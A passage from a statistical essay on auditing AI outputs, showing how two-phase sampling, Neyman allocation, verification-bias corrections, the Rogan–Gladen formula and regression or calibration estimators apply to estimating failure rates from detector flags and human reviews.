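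Using the questionnaire reduces the standard error by 9% and yields 40 more cases, but the investigators must score the questionnaires, draw a second sample, keep track of the weights and persuade people to take part twice. Even if the questionnaires were free, the standard error could not fall below 0.64 points. If an interview cost less than about 4.4 times as much as a questionnaire, the simple random sample would give the better estimate.

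Newman, Shrout and Bland (1990), in *The efficiency of two-phase designs in prevalence surveys of mental disorders*, came to a similar view. They used a mathematical model to show that two phases can improve both the estimate and the detection of cases in situations that investigators are likely to meet. But they warned that the gain is modest in some applications and may not justify the added complexity. They also examined a survey of 3,258 residents of Edmonton, Canada. It had used both the General Health Questionnaire, a screening test, and the Diagnostic Interview Schedule, a structured diagnostic interview, so they could work out how a two-phase design would have changed the survey's efficiency.

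Screening can also make an estimate less precise. *Sample sizes for a double sampling design* (Valliant, Dever and Kreuter, 2020) documents software that calculates the best size for each phase and compares the result with a simple random sample of equal cost. Its example has four groups of equal size, with rates of 2%, 12%, 37% and 54%. Screening costs 10 per person and the full measurement costs 50. With these figures, the two-phase design has a variance about 6% higher than the simple random sample, and Rao's fraction is above 1 in the two groups with the highest rates. Screening would lower the variance only if the full measurement cost more than about seven times as much as screening.

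Another idea for saving on interviews is to classify people again with the cheap test. *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation* (Bekmetjev, VanBruggen and colleagues, 2012) considered this as an alternative to two-phase sampling. Repeating the same test is unlikely to help much with AI outputs. A keyword filter makes the same mistake every time it runs on the same output, and a language model will often repeat its mistakes too, so agreement between two runs is weak evidence that either is right.

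### Missed cases cost more than false alarms

Deming encountered the question of whether screening saves money while working on several psychiatric surveys. Trained interviewers were to sort a large sample into people with and without apparent illness so that the psychiatrist could concentrate on the first group. According to the Deming Institute, his 1977 essay on screening argues that such a test saves money only if it is relatively cheap and produces few *false negatives*, which are ill people whom the test passes as healthy. *False positives*, healthy people whom the test flags, matter much less. Deming thought that few people appreciated this principle, which he did not present as new, and that worked calculations were hard to find.

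The running example can supply one. The detector makes 14,000 false positives and 1,960 false negatives. Under Neyman allocation, 25,000 reviews give a standard error of about 0.033 percentage points. The table shows how many reviews the operator would need for the same standard error with a different detector, if the log still contained 7,960 failures:

| Detector | Flagged outputs | Failures missed | Reviews needed |
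|---|---|---|---|
| As in the running example | 20,000 | 1,960 | 25,000 |
| Half as many false positives | 13,000 | 1,960 | 22,900 |
| Half as many false negatives | 20,980 | 980 | 14,900 |
| Half as many false negatives, twice as many flags | 40,000 | 980 | 18,600 |

Removing 980 false negatives saves about 10,100 reviews, while removing 7,000 false positives saves about 2,100. This is because the number of reviews depends on the sum, over the strata, of each stratum's share of the outputs times its standard deviation (WₕSₕ). The unflagged stratum contributes 83% of that sum, and its standard deviation comes almost entirely from the failures the detector missed.

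In the last row of the table, the operator lowers the detector's threshold. Only 17% of the flagged outputs are then failures, down from 30%, but the operator needs a quarter fewer reviews. An operator who insists on reviewing every flagged output could not use this threshold, because the flagged outputs alone would take 40,000 reviews. A policy of full review therefore gives operators a reason to set a strict threshold, which leaves more failures among the unflagged outputs, where they take the most reviews to count.

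Deming also noticed that if a psychiatrist interviews only the people who were flagged, the interviews will reveal the false positives but never the false negatives.

### Interviewing everyone who screens positive

Shrout and Newman (1989), in *Design of two-phase prevalence surveys of rare disorders*, required that every person who screened positive be interviewed. They then looked for the best number of people to screen and the best share of the negatives to interview.

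In many psychiatric surveys, the best design already meets this requirement. The invented survey above would interview all the flagged people, because Rao's fraction for them is above 1. With that questionnaire, interviewing all of them gives the best estimate whenever an interview costs less than about 17 times as much as a screening.

It can be costly elsewhere, as a study of American veterans shows. In 1982 a census of patients in Veterans Administration hospitals asked whether patients from the Vietnam era had served in Vietnam. The answers came from medical records, which were unreliable and often incomplete. Stockford and Page (1984) therefore checked the military records of a subsample:

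| Medical record | Patients | Military records checked | Had served in Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 755 | 67 | 73% |
| No | 804 | 72 | 15% |
| Not available | 505 | 505 | 42% |

The researchers checked every patient in the "not available" group, for whom the medical records had no information, and roughly one in ten patients in the other two groups. They estimated, after weighting, that 43% had served in Vietnam, with a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. With the same 644 checks, a simple random sample would have reduced the standard error to 1.9 points, and proportional sampling from the three groups would have reduced it to 1.7. Checking the whole "not available" group took 505 of the 644 checks, although the group contained only a quarter of the patients. Neyman allocation would have assigned it about 180.

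### Four ways to spend 25,000 reviews

The log in the running example is a more extreme case, because its flagged stratum is so small. The detector has already scored all 1,000,000 outputs, so its cost no longer matters, and the operator only has to divide 25,000 reviews:

| Design | Flagged outputs read | Unflagged outputs read | Standard error (percentage points) | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
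| Every flag, the rest at random | 20,000 | 5,000 | 0.062 | 6,010 |
| Half of the flags, the rest at random | 10,000 | 15,000 | 0.036 | 3,030 |
| Neyman allocation | 4,330 | 20,670 | 0.033 | 1,340 |
| Simple random sample of the log | 500 | 24,500 | 0.055 | 199 |

The numbers of failures are averages over many possible samples, as are the numbers of outputs read under the simple random sample.

Reviewing every flagged case gives the least accurate of the four estimates, worse even than the simple random sample, which doesn't use the detector. Reviewing all 20,000 flagged cases removes the sampling error from 2% of the log but leaves only 5,000 reviews for the other 98%. Weighting the two strata in the simple random sample by their known sizes would reduce its standard error to about 0.049 points.

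The same design finds 30 times as many failures as the simple random sample and more than four times as many as Neyman allocation. It takes about 4 reviews to find each failure, compared with about 19 under Neyman allocation and 126 in the simple random sample.

The second row suggests that the conflict is milder than it looks at the extremes. Reading half of the flags finds more than twice as many failures as Neyman allocation and raises the standard error by only about a tenth. Small departures from the best division again do little harm. Most of the increase in standard error comes when the last flagged reviews replace audits of unflagged outputs, which are by then few. If the operator reads 15,000 flags and 10,000 unflagged outputs, the standard error is 0.044 points. Replacing 5,000 of those unflagged outputs with the last 5,000 flags raises it to 0.062.

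### When the system keeps producing outputs

An operator who wants the failure rate of an ongoing process, and not only of one log, can also decide how many outputs to run the detector on. That makes the cost of a detector run relevant, and Rao's rule applies. In the running example B is 0.0417, so if every review costs c, the best fractions are

flagged: v₁ = (0.458/0.0417) · √(c′/c) = 10.98 · √(c′/c)

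unflagged: v₀ = (0.0447/0.0417) · √(c′/c) = 1.07 · √(c′/c)

The fraction for flagged outputs reaches 1 when c/c′ is 10.98², or about 120. For estimation, the operator should therefore review every flagged output only if one review costs less than about 120 detector runs. If a review costs $10, a detector run would have to cost more than about 8 cents. A large language model that reads long transcripts may well cost that much. A keyword filter or small classifier costs far less, so an operator using one should review only some of the flagged outputs. At a ratio of 1,000, the best fractions are 35% of the flagged outputs and 3.4% of the unflagged ones.

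The limit of 120 is specific to this detector. For a rare failure, the limit is roughly the number of false positives per true positive divided by the share of outputs that the detector flags, here 2.33/0.02. If half of the flagged outputs were failures, the limit would drop to about 51 detector runs, and if only a fifth were, it would rise to about 208. Flags that are nearly always right need less checking. The limit in the invented survey is much lower, at 17, because its questionnaire flags a share ten times as large.

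Shrout and Newman's requirement to review every flagged case adds little to the standard error in this example. Suppose one review uses as much of the budget as 1,000 detector runs, and the whole budget would cover 25,000 reviews. Rao's rule gives a standard error of 0.0343 percentage points for the failure rate of the process. If the operator must review every flagged output but can choose how many outputs to score, the best plan is to score about 242,000 outputs, then review all 4,840 flagged ones and about 19,900 unflagged ones. This gives a standard error of 0.0348 points, compared with 0.056 points for a simple random sample of 25,000.

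So full review spoils the estimate only when there are more flagged outputs than the budget can cover, and an operator can avoid that by scoring fewer outputs. This is a good solution for a psychiatric survey. The investigators screen fewer people and interview everyone whose result suggests illness. People outside the sample never fill in a questionnaire, so no one gets an alarming result without an interview.

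An operator might instead run the detector on every output, perhaps to block bad ones or send alerts. Reading all the flagged outputs in a random quarter of the log would give about the same accuracy as in the calculation above, but it would leave some 15,000 flagged outputs in the rest of the log unread, about 4,500 of them failures. This wouldn't harm the estimate, but it might harm the users who received those outputs.

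### What it is worth to find a failure

McNamee, in *Two-Phase Sampling for Simultaneous Prevalence Estimation and Case Detection* (2004), accepted that two-phase designs are not necessarily justified by the accuracy of their estimates, but she saw two other reasons to use them. Investigators may need cases for a later study, such as a clinical trial. There may also be an ethical reason, if the design finds more treatable patients whose illness nobody had noticed than a simple random sample would.

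She proposed combining the two aims in a single calculation by assigning different notional costs to investigating a case and investigating a noncase. The investigators then look for the most efficient design at these costs. The lower the cost assigned to a case, the more the design favors people who are likely to be ill.

The log shows how such prices work. Let every review cost 1 and let every failure found earn back g. A flagged review then costs 1 − 0.3g on average, and an unflagged one 1 − 0.002g. Putting these costs into the allocation rule for strata with unequal costs, and keeping the total at 25,000 reviews, gives the following numbers of flagged reviews:

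| Value of finding one failure, in reviews (g) | Flagged outputs to read |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,330 |
| 1 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 6,200 |
| 3 | 9,900 |
| 3.3 or more | all or nearly all |

At g = 0 this is plain Neyman allocation. As g increases, the number of flagged outputs to review rises slowly at first, and an operator who thinks a failure is worth three reviews should still leave about half of the flagged outputs unread. The number then rises sharply at about g = 1/0.3, or 3.3, because a reviewer must read that many flagged outputs on average to find one failure. When a failure is worth at least that many reviews, reading a flagged output is worthwhile even if it adds nothing to the estimate.

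McNamee compared two versions of her method with Shrout and Newman's scheme, which she called "ethical", and with the best scheme for estimation alone, all on the same budget. One version found the most cases and had the highest share of cases among the people it investigated, but it had the largest standard errors. The other found about as many cases as Shrout and Newman's scheme, had a higher share of cases among those investigated, and appeared to be more efficient at finding them. Interviewing every positive is therefore not always the cheapest way to find a given number of cases.

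Defenders of full review would reply that they care about each person who tests positive, not about maximizing the number of cases found. That person may be ill, and treatment might help. In their view, an investigator who sets the result aside because the estimate doesn't need it has decided to leave the person without help. Anyone who knows of a probable harm has, on this view, a duty to find out whether it is real and to put it right, even if the prevalence estimate is already accurate.

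How strongly the argument applies to AI outputs depends on whether someone can still fix the failure. If a chatbot gave a user the wrong dose of a medicine, the company can contact the user. If an AI agent put a security hole into a customer's code, someone can repair it. In such cases finding a failure is surely worth more than three or four reviews, and the operator should read every flagged output. The argument is much weaker for a clumsy answer from last month, or for a log without user names, where the reviewer can only count the failures. Reading every flagged output also means reading the 14,000 out of 20,000 that are acceptable, which may expose private conversations for no benefit to the people who had them.

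An operator who has to read every flagged output can still match the accuracy of Neyman allocation on 25,000 reviews by auditing about 17,800 unflagged outputs instead of 5,000. This takes 37,800 reviews in all, 12,800 more than the original budget. The operator also finds about 4,700 more failures than under Neyman allocation, or one for every 2.7 extra reviews. If the budget is fixed at 25,000, the operator has to choose between reading every flag and getting the more accurate estimate, and the table of designs shows what each choice gives up.

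When an estimate is urgent, the reviewers can read the flagged outputs in random order, so that the first 4,330 are a random sample of the stratum. Together with 20,670 audits, these give an estimate with a standard error of 0.033 points. The reviewers can then read the remaining 15,670 flagged outputs as time allows, to find the other 4,700 or so failures and repair what they can.

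## 1978 to 1994: estimating what the detector misses and correcting its counts

An operator who has reviewed the flagged outputs and a random sample of the rest can also estimate how many failures the detector misses. Medical researchers wanted the same figure for their diagnostic tests. In 1983 they gained a method for estimating it when doctors had checked only some of the patients, and in 1994 a rule for choosing which patients to check. A formula from 1978 uses a test's known error rates to convert the number of positive results into an estimate of how many people are ill. It seems to offer a failure rate without new reviews, and researchers now apply it to AI models that judge other models' answers.

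### Recall

*Recall* is the share of all failures that the detector flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged outputs that are failures. Medical papers call them sensitivity and positive predictive value. In the running example, precision is 30%, which we can establish by reviewing only the flagged outputs. Recall is 6,000/7,960, or about 75%. Estimating recall also requires an audit of unflagged outputs, because the 7,960 includes failures that the detector missed.

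The reviewers find 6,000 failures among the flagged outputs and about 10 in the audit. Dividing 6,000 by 6,010 gives a recall of 99.8%, which is far too high because the reviewers read every flagged output but only 1 in 196 of the others, so the calculation leaves out nearly all the missed failures. The same imbalance inflates the false positive rate. The detector flagged 74% of the acceptable outputs that the reviewers read (14,000 of 18,990), but only 1.4% of those in the whole log.

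Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) uses an invented group of 1,000 people, 100 of them ill, and a test with a recall of 80%. If doctors verify everyone who tests positive and a tenth of those who test negative, recall calculated from the verified patients alone is 98%. Precision is still correct, because it is calculated only from people who tested positive.

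Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the correction in 1983. They used Bayes' rule to write recall in terms of quantities that uneven checking does not distort:

recall = W₁ · p₁ / (W₁ · p₁ + W₀ · p₀)

The detector's counts give the shares W₁ and W₀, and the reviews give the failure rate within each stratum. With k failures in the audit, the estimated recall is 6,000/(6,000 + 196 · k), which is 75.4% when k = 10. In about 96 out of 100 audits, k falls between 4 and 16, which puts the estimated recall between 66% and 88%.

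The correction can be large. Alonzo applies it to a study of 487 patients who came to an emergency room with chest pain. All had a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound test of the heart, but only 78 had angiography, which the study used to determine whether they had coronary artery disease. These 78 included 62.5% of the patients with a positive ultrasound and 6.9% of those with a negative one. Among the 78, the ultrasound detected 74% of the cases of disease, but the correction lowers that estimate to 24%.

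The corrected recall of 24% may be wrong too. Of the 28 patients who had angiography after a negative ultrasound, 15 had the disease, and the correction assumes the same proportion among the 379 others who tested negative. But doctors may well have chosen those 28 for other worrying signs. With no assumption about the patients who never had angiography, the recall could be anywhere from 10% to 83%. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that the correction assumes patients with the same test result are chosen at random, and that the data cannot be used to test this. In a random audit the assumption is true because the operator draws the sample at random.

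De Groot and colleagues also warn against checking positives and negatives in different ways. In one study of a test for elbow fractures, researchers planned to X-ray patients who tested positive and to telephone those who tested negative about a week later. Some of the second group had an X-ray anyway. De Groot and colleagues used only the X-ray results, corrected for which patients had been X-rayed, and found that a negative result was less reliable than the study had reported.

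### Dividing the reviews to estimate recall

The best division of reviews changes when the operator wants to know recall. Write R for recall. A small error in W₁p₁ changes the estimate of R by (1 − R)/p times that error, and a small error in W₀p₀ changes it by R/p times that error, in the opposite direction. The variance is therefore approximately

V(R̂) = (1/p²) · [(1 − R)² · W₁²S₁²/n₁ + R² · W₀²S₀²/n₀]

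This has the same form as the variance that Neyman minimized, so the same argument gives the best ratio of flagged to unflagged reviews:

n₁/n₀ = (1 − R) · W₁S₁ / (R · W₀S₀)

If the detector catches most failures, R is much larger than 1 − R and nearly all the reviews should go to unflagged outputs.

Irwig, Glasziou and colleagues (1994), in *Efficient study designs to assess the accuracy of screening tests*, used Begg and Greenes's formulas to work out the best way to divide verifications between people who test positive and people who test negative. In their example, the test has a recall of 70% and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, and 1% of the population is ill. People who test positive should then make up 6.2% of those verified, compared with 1.7% if everyone had the same chance of verification. This reduces the total number of verifications by 11%. The saving is about half when recall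 is 30% and negligible when it is above 80%. McNamee (2002), in *Optimal designs of two‐stage studies for estimation of sensitivity*, likewise found that proportional allocation is nearly the best for estimating recall in most cases when the disease is rare.

For 25,000 reviews of the running example, the results are:

| Design | Flagged outputs read | Unflagged outputs read | Standard error of recall (percentage points) | Standard error of failure rate (percentage points) |
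|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag, the rest at random | 20,000 | 5,000 | 5.8 | 0.062 |
| Neyman allocation for the failure rate | 4,330 | 20,670 | 2.9 | 0.033 |
| Best division for recall | 1,600 | 23,400 | 2.8 | 0.036 |
| Proportional allocation | 500 | 24,500 | 2.9 | 0.049 |

Reading every flagged output doubles the standard error of recall. The other three designs estimate recall almost equally well, so an operator who wants both recall and the failure rate can use Neyman allocation for the failure rate.

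### Two ways to use a fallible count

Tenenbein's double sampling method (1970) uses accurate checks on a random sample of everyone to correct a classification that is easier to obtain but sometimes wrong. Swensen's *Estimating Change in a Proportion by Combining Measurements* (1988) applied it to Norwegian labor statistics. Administrative registers record whether each person belongs to the labor force, but they are often out of date. Quarterly interviews establish the correct status for a random sample. Tenenbein's estimate splits the sample by register status, finds the proportion actually in the labor force in each part, and weights each proportion by that part's share of the register. The formula is again W₁ · p̂₁ + W₀ · p̂₀, but the reviews are drawn from the whole log instead of separately from each stratum.

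Tenenbein also found a simple expression for the variance. If the detector has scored N outputs from a process and reviewers have read n of them, it is approximately

V = p(1 − p) · [(1 − K)/n + K/N]

K is the square of the correlation between the flags and the true outcomes, which equals W₁W₀(p₁ − p₀)²/(p(1 − p)). It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one whose flags are uncorrelated with the outcomes. The detector in the running example classifies 98.4% of outputs correctly, but its K is only 0.22 because nearly all of its correct decisions are on acceptable outputs that it didn't flag. Because K is low, weighting the strata in a random sample of 25,000 reviews lowers the standard error only from 0.055 to 0.049 percentage points.

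Tenenbein's estimate uses the failure rate among flagged outputs. Rogan and Gladen, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), began instead with how often a test is positive among the ill and among the healthy. They showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the adjustment. Let q be the share of outputs that the detector flags, R its recall, and f its *false-positive rate*, the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. Every flag falls on either a failure or an acceptable output, so

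q = R · p + f · (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

p = (q − f) / (R − f)

In the running example, q is 2%, R is 75.4% and f is 14,000/992,040, or 1.41%, so the formula gives 0.0059/0.7397, or 0.796%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for the failure rate of an AI system, provided that R exceeds f.

The Rogan–Gladen formula makes poor use of new reviews. If the operator estimates R and f from a random sample of n reviews and the detector has scored a very large number of outputs, the formula's estimate has variance p(1 − p)(1 − K)/(K · n). This is 1/K times the variance of Tenenbein's estimate from the same reviews. In the running example, with 25,000 reviews, the standard error is about 0.10 percentage points, compared with 0.049 for Tenenbein's estimate. Even the plain failure rate in the sample, which ignores the detector,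 has a smaller standard error of 0.055 points. The formula is more precise than the plain rate only if K is above one half.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that the Rogan–Gladen formula is less efficient than the maximum likelihood estimate, which in this setting is Tenenbein's. It also compared the two on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, with language models as judges and human labels for a tenth of the votes. The Rogan–Gladen intervals for the share of votes that one chatbot won were 76 to 96 percentage points wide on average, almost useless for a quantity that must lie between 0% and 100%. The maximum likelihood intervals were 27 to 30 points wide.

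### Narrow gaps and impossible answers

The formula divides by R − f, so a small difference between R and f magnifies any error in q, R or f. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the Rogan–Gladen intervals for a judge with 60% recall and a 40% false-positive rate were roughly ten times as wide as those from the best methods. If R equals f, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that such a test is positive equally often whatever the true rate, so its results contain no information about that rate.

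When failures are rare, the formula is unreliable even if the gap between recall and the false-positive rate f is wide. In the running example, 70% of the flags are false positives, which the formula must subtract. Each 0.1-point error in f changes the estimate by about 0.13 points, so assuming that f is 1.3% gives a failure rate of 0.94%, while assuming 2.1% gives −0.14%. Errors in recall matter much less. Assuming a recall of 65% instead of 75% raises the estimate only to 0.93%.

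The formula can give a negative estimate. RDocumentation, a site with manuals for the statistical language R, gives the example of a blood test for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* that wrongly flags 7.3% of uninfected people. Among 151 uninfected children, it would produce about 11 positives on average. In a real group of 151 children, only 6 tested positive, so the formula estimates that −4% of them were infected. Researchers can report zero instead, but the negative value suggests that the false-positive rate may not apply to these children, or that chance strongly affected the result.

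Edwards and colleagues show how much a corrected estimate can depend on a few validation cases. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The researchers took the test's error rates from another study, which included only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Without that one false positive, the corrected prevalence would have been about 5.7%.

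### Error rates from another time or another model

The formula is most attractive when someone has already measured R and f, because the operator then needs no new reviews. But those rates must hold for the outputs the detector is scoring now.

Sometimes this is a reasonable assumption. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2021) considers statistical agencies that check a classifier once and then use it for months. If the checked sample comes from the current population, an estimator like Tenenbein's always has a lower mean squared error than one like Rogan and Gladen's. If the true rate then changes while R and f stay the same, the Rogan–Gladen type can have the lower error. For example, if the failure rate in the running example doubles to 1.592%, the detector flags 2.59% of outputs and the Rogan–Gladen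 formula gives the right answer. Tenenbein's method with last month's 30% and 0.2% gives only 0.97%, because 46% of the flags are now failures rather than 30%.

Meertens and colleagues think that stable error rates are plausible when the true category causes the features that the classifier uses, as when a disease causes symptoms. Error rates may be less stable for AI outputs. If a new group of users writes in a style that raises f from 1.41% to 1.6% while the true failure rate stays at 0.796%, the formula with the old f gives a failure rate of 1.05%, and the operator would see a false rise of almost a third.

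Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge's error rates can differ greatly between two models answering the same questions. He compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test for language models. With Mistral Large as the judge, the gap R − f was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but correcting both models' scores with one set of error rates made Gemma look 33 points less accurate. The 95% interval ran from 19 to 49 points less, so all of it had the wrong sign. Checking R and f separately for each model would have revealed the problem, but it requires the human labeling that sharing the rates was meant to avoid.

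### Human labels for direct review or for checking a judge

An operator who has to pay for new human labels can use them for direct review or to measure a judge's error rates. Choi, Kuai and colleagues compared these options in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (October 2026), using 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and 1,000 from MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images. The correct answers are known, so the researchers could hide the answers, reveal a few as if a person had just reviewed those outputs, and compare each estimate with the truth.

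For direct review, they prompted each model to rate its confidence in its answers and sorted the outputs into strata by that rating. The ratings were often far too high. On MMMU-Pro, one model's average confidence was 59.6 points above its accuracy. Neither inaccurate ratings nor a bad detector biases the estimate.

They then simulated audits of GPT-5.5, which answered 80.54% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, and repeated each audit 5,000 times. With 200 labels, the typical (root-mean-square) errors were:

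| Division of 200 labels among strata | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 4.56 |
| Proportional | 2.46 |
| Neyman, with the true standard deviations | 2.41 |

A plain random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so stratifying by confidence helped a little, but sampling equal numbers from each stratum did much worse than not stratifying. Most outputs were in a few large strata, and equal allocation used too many labels on the small ones.

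Choi and colleagues also describe a way to approximate Neyman allocation without knowing the standard deviations. Reviewers first read a pilot sample of 10 outputs from each stratum. The calculation adds half a failure to the count and one to the number of reviews, so that a pilot without failures doesn't give a standard deviation of zero. If the pilot in the running example found 3 failures among 10 flagged outputs and none among 10 unflagged ones, this method would assign about 1,100 of the 25,000 reviews to flagged outputs. The standard error would be 0.039 percentage points, compared with 0.033 for perfect Neyman allocation. In the final estimate, the pilot outputs represent only themselves, and the later reviews represent the rest of the stratum. Pooling the pilot with the later reviews could introduce bias, because the pilot results influence how many reviews follow.

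To test judges, Choi and colleagues had each of eight models judge the answers of the other seven, which makes 56 pairs on each benchmark. They corrected the judges' verdicts with the Rogan–Gladen formula. If the judge can score an unlimited number of answers, the number of human labels for direct random review divided by the number for checking the judge, at the same accuracy, is

η = p(1 − p)(R − f)² / [p√(R(1 − R)) + (1 − p)√(f(1 − f))]²

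Here R is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and f is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Checking the judge takes fewer labels only if η is above 1. It was above 1 for 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro and for none on MMMU-Pro.

The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, with an η of 1.45, which means about 31% fewer human labels than direct review. About 84% of Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts on GPT-5.5 were correct, only slightly more than the 81% or so that a judge would get right by accepting every answer. Its η was 0.25, so checking it would take four times as many labels as direct review. The detector in the running example would have an η of 0.30 even though it classifies about 98.4% of outputs correctly.

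Even the six favorable pairs save money only if human labels cost enough to justify paying for the judge. The break-even price per label was 9 cents for GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, between 34 and 80 cents for three other pairs, and $4.33 and $21.55 for the remaining two.

Several idealizations in this comparison favor the judges. The formula for η assumes that the auditor can check the judge on the best mix of correct and incorrect answers, but nobody knows which answers are correct until a person labels them, and the formula omits the work of finding them. Choi and colleagues also calculated each judge's error rates from the complete answer key for the same outputs, so the rates could not drift. And they compared the judges with plain random review, which is less accurate than the stratified review they had just tested. Other simplifications could favor either side: all the questions were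 multiple-choice, the human labels had no errors, and the models failed far more often than the system in the running example.

The choice of correction puts judges at a disadvantage in this comparison. When the random sample of human labels is large, Tenenbein's estimate never requires more labels than direct random review, because 1 − K cannot exceed 1. A weak judge still saves few labels. The 50 unfavorable pairs on MMLU-Pro are therefore evidence against using new labels for the Rogan–Gladen correction, but these judges could still help sort outputs into strata before human review.

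## 1976 to 2014: adding the detector's score and the doubly robust estimator

A flag records only whether an output's score was above the threshold. The score contains more information, because outputs just below the threshold usually fail more often than outputs far below it. Suppose that 98,000 of the 980,000 unflagged outputs in the running example are *near misses*, with scores just below the threshold, and that 1% of them fail. The other 882,000 have low scores, and about 0.11% of them fail. Each group then contains 980 of the 1,960 failures that the detector missed.

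The operator could make the near misses a third stratum, but a score can take thousands of values, and the log may also record the length, language and topic of every output. Dividing the outputs by all of these would leave many strata without any reviews. From the 1970s onward, survey statisticians, and later biostatisticians, avoided this problem by combining all the information about an output into one prediction.

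### Predict every outcome, then correct the predictions

Let mᵢ be the predicted probability that output i is a failure. It can come from the detector's score, a statistical model or a guess. Cassel, Särndal and Wretman (1976), in *Some results on generalized difference estimation and generalized regression estimation for finite populations*, studied an estimate that averages the predictions over the whole population and then adds the average prediction error found in the sample. In the notation of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, where δᵢ is 1 for a reviewed output and 0 otherwise, this *difference estimator* is

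p̂ = (1/N) · Σ mᵢ + (1/N) · Σ δᵢ · (yᵢ − mᵢ)/πᵢ

Both sums run over the entire log. The second term is a Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the average of yᵢ − mᵢ, so its mean over all possible draws equals that average exactly. Adding the first term cancels the predictions and leaves the true failure rate p. The proof requires only that every πᵢ is above zero and that the draw does not affect the predictions. In 2023, AI researchers rederived the same estimator and called it prediction-powered inference.

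Even badly wrong predictions leave the estimate correct on average. Suppose the operator predicts a failure rate of 20% for every flagged output and 1% for every unflagged one, which makes 13,800 failures in total. Reviewers find 6,000 failures among the flagged outputs instead of the predicted 4,000, so the correction adds 2,000. In the audit they find 10 instead of the predicted 50. Each audited output represents 196 unflagged outputs, so the correction subtracts 40 × 196 = 7,840. The result is 7,960 failures, or 0.796%.

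When the number of audits is fixed, any prediction that is the same for all outputs in a stratum cancels out like this. A score therefore changes the estimate only if it varies within the unflagged stratum. Suppose the predictions are now 1% for near misses and 0.11% for the rest. An audit of 5,000 should contain 500 near misses, but suppose the draw picks 530. The predictions then give 10.27 failures in the audit. If the reviewers find 10, the correction lowers the estimate from 0.796% to 0.791%, because the audit contained 30 more near misses than expected.

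This adjustment amounts to only about a quarter of one audited failure. When failures are this rare, a score with these failure rates reduces the estimate's variance by less than half a percent.

Bad predictions can increase the variance much more than that. The standard error of the difference estimator depends on how much the errors yᵢ − mᵢ vary within the sampled stratum. Suppose the detector scores near misses 0.5 and all other unflagged outputs 0, and the operator treats these scores as probabilities. The estimate remains unbiased, but its standard error rises from 0.062 to 0.21 percentage points. Mistakes of this size are realistic, since Choi and colleagues found a model whose average confidence was almost 60 points above its accuracy.

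### Letting the reviews rescale the score

The remedy is to fit a line to the reviewed outputs and use α + β · mᵢ as the prediction instead of mᵢ. This gives the *regression estimator*:

p̂ = (1/N) · Σ (α + β · mᵢ) + (1/N) · Σ δᵢ · (yᵢ − α − β · mᵢ)/πᵢ

The operator chooses α and β by weighted least squares, giving each reviewed output a weight of 1/πᵢ. When the line is fitted within the unflagged stratum, β is about 0.018 for the detector with scores of 0.5 and 0. The line then predicts a failure rate 0.9 percentage points higher for near misses than for other unflagged outputs, which is the true difference, and the standard error falls back to just under 0.062.

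Lumley, Shaw and Dai (2011) show in *Connections between Survey Calibration Estimators and Semiparametric Models for Incomplete Data* that in large samples this adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the predictions and the outcomes. This holds even if the failures don't follow a straight line. Fitting the line to the same reviews introduces a small bias, but it shrinks faster than the standard error as the sample grows. The error from fitting becomes important when there are many weak predictors. An audit that finds ten failures can support one or perhaps two coefficients.

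A weighted fit with an intercept makes the weighted errors add up to zero, so the correction term is zero and analysts often leave it out. This is safe only if they fitted the line to a probability sample of the log whose failure rate they are estimating. An operator who takes α and β from last month's log needs the correction, because without it any change in how scores relate to failures will bias the estimate.

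Adjusting the weights gives the same gain without any predictions. In the audit with 530 near misses, each near miss could stand for 98,000/530, or about 185 outputs, instead of 196. Each of the 4,470 others would stand for about 197. If five of the ten failures are near misses, the estimate is again 0.791%. Survey statisticians call this adjustment *calibration*. According to *Optimal linear estimation in two-phase sampling* (2022), regression and calibration are the two general approaches in this literature, and they give identical estimates only under some conditions.

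Many statisticians have found it paradoxical that calibration works. The operator knows that the inclusion probability is exactly 1/196, yet replacing it with the proportion actually drawn makes the estimate more accurate. Lumley and colleagues explain that the known weights give only an estimate of the number of near misses in the log, while the adjusted weights give the true number. Fitting the weights also adds some error, but in a large sample it adds less than it removes.

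### The augmented estimator

Biostatisticians arrived at the same formula while working on data that were missing for reasons outside their control. Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao (1994), in *Estimation of Regression Coefficients When Some Regressors are not Always Observed*, considered studies in which some measurements are absent for some people, either by design or by accident. They proposed a class of estimators based on inverse-probability weighting and developed it further in 1995. For a failure rate, their *augmented inverse-probability weighted estimator* is

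p̂ = (1/N) · Σ [δᵢ · yᵢ/π̂ᵢ + (1 − δᵢ/π̂ᵢ) · m̂ᵢ]

The first part is ordinary weighting. The second part adds information from the predictions, including those for outputs that nobody reviewed. The hats on π̂ᵢ and m̂ᵢ indicate that the analyst may have had to estimate both. Rearranging the terms gives

p̂ = (1/N) · Σ [m̂ᵢ + δᵢ · (yᵢ − m̂ᵢ)/π̂ᵢ]

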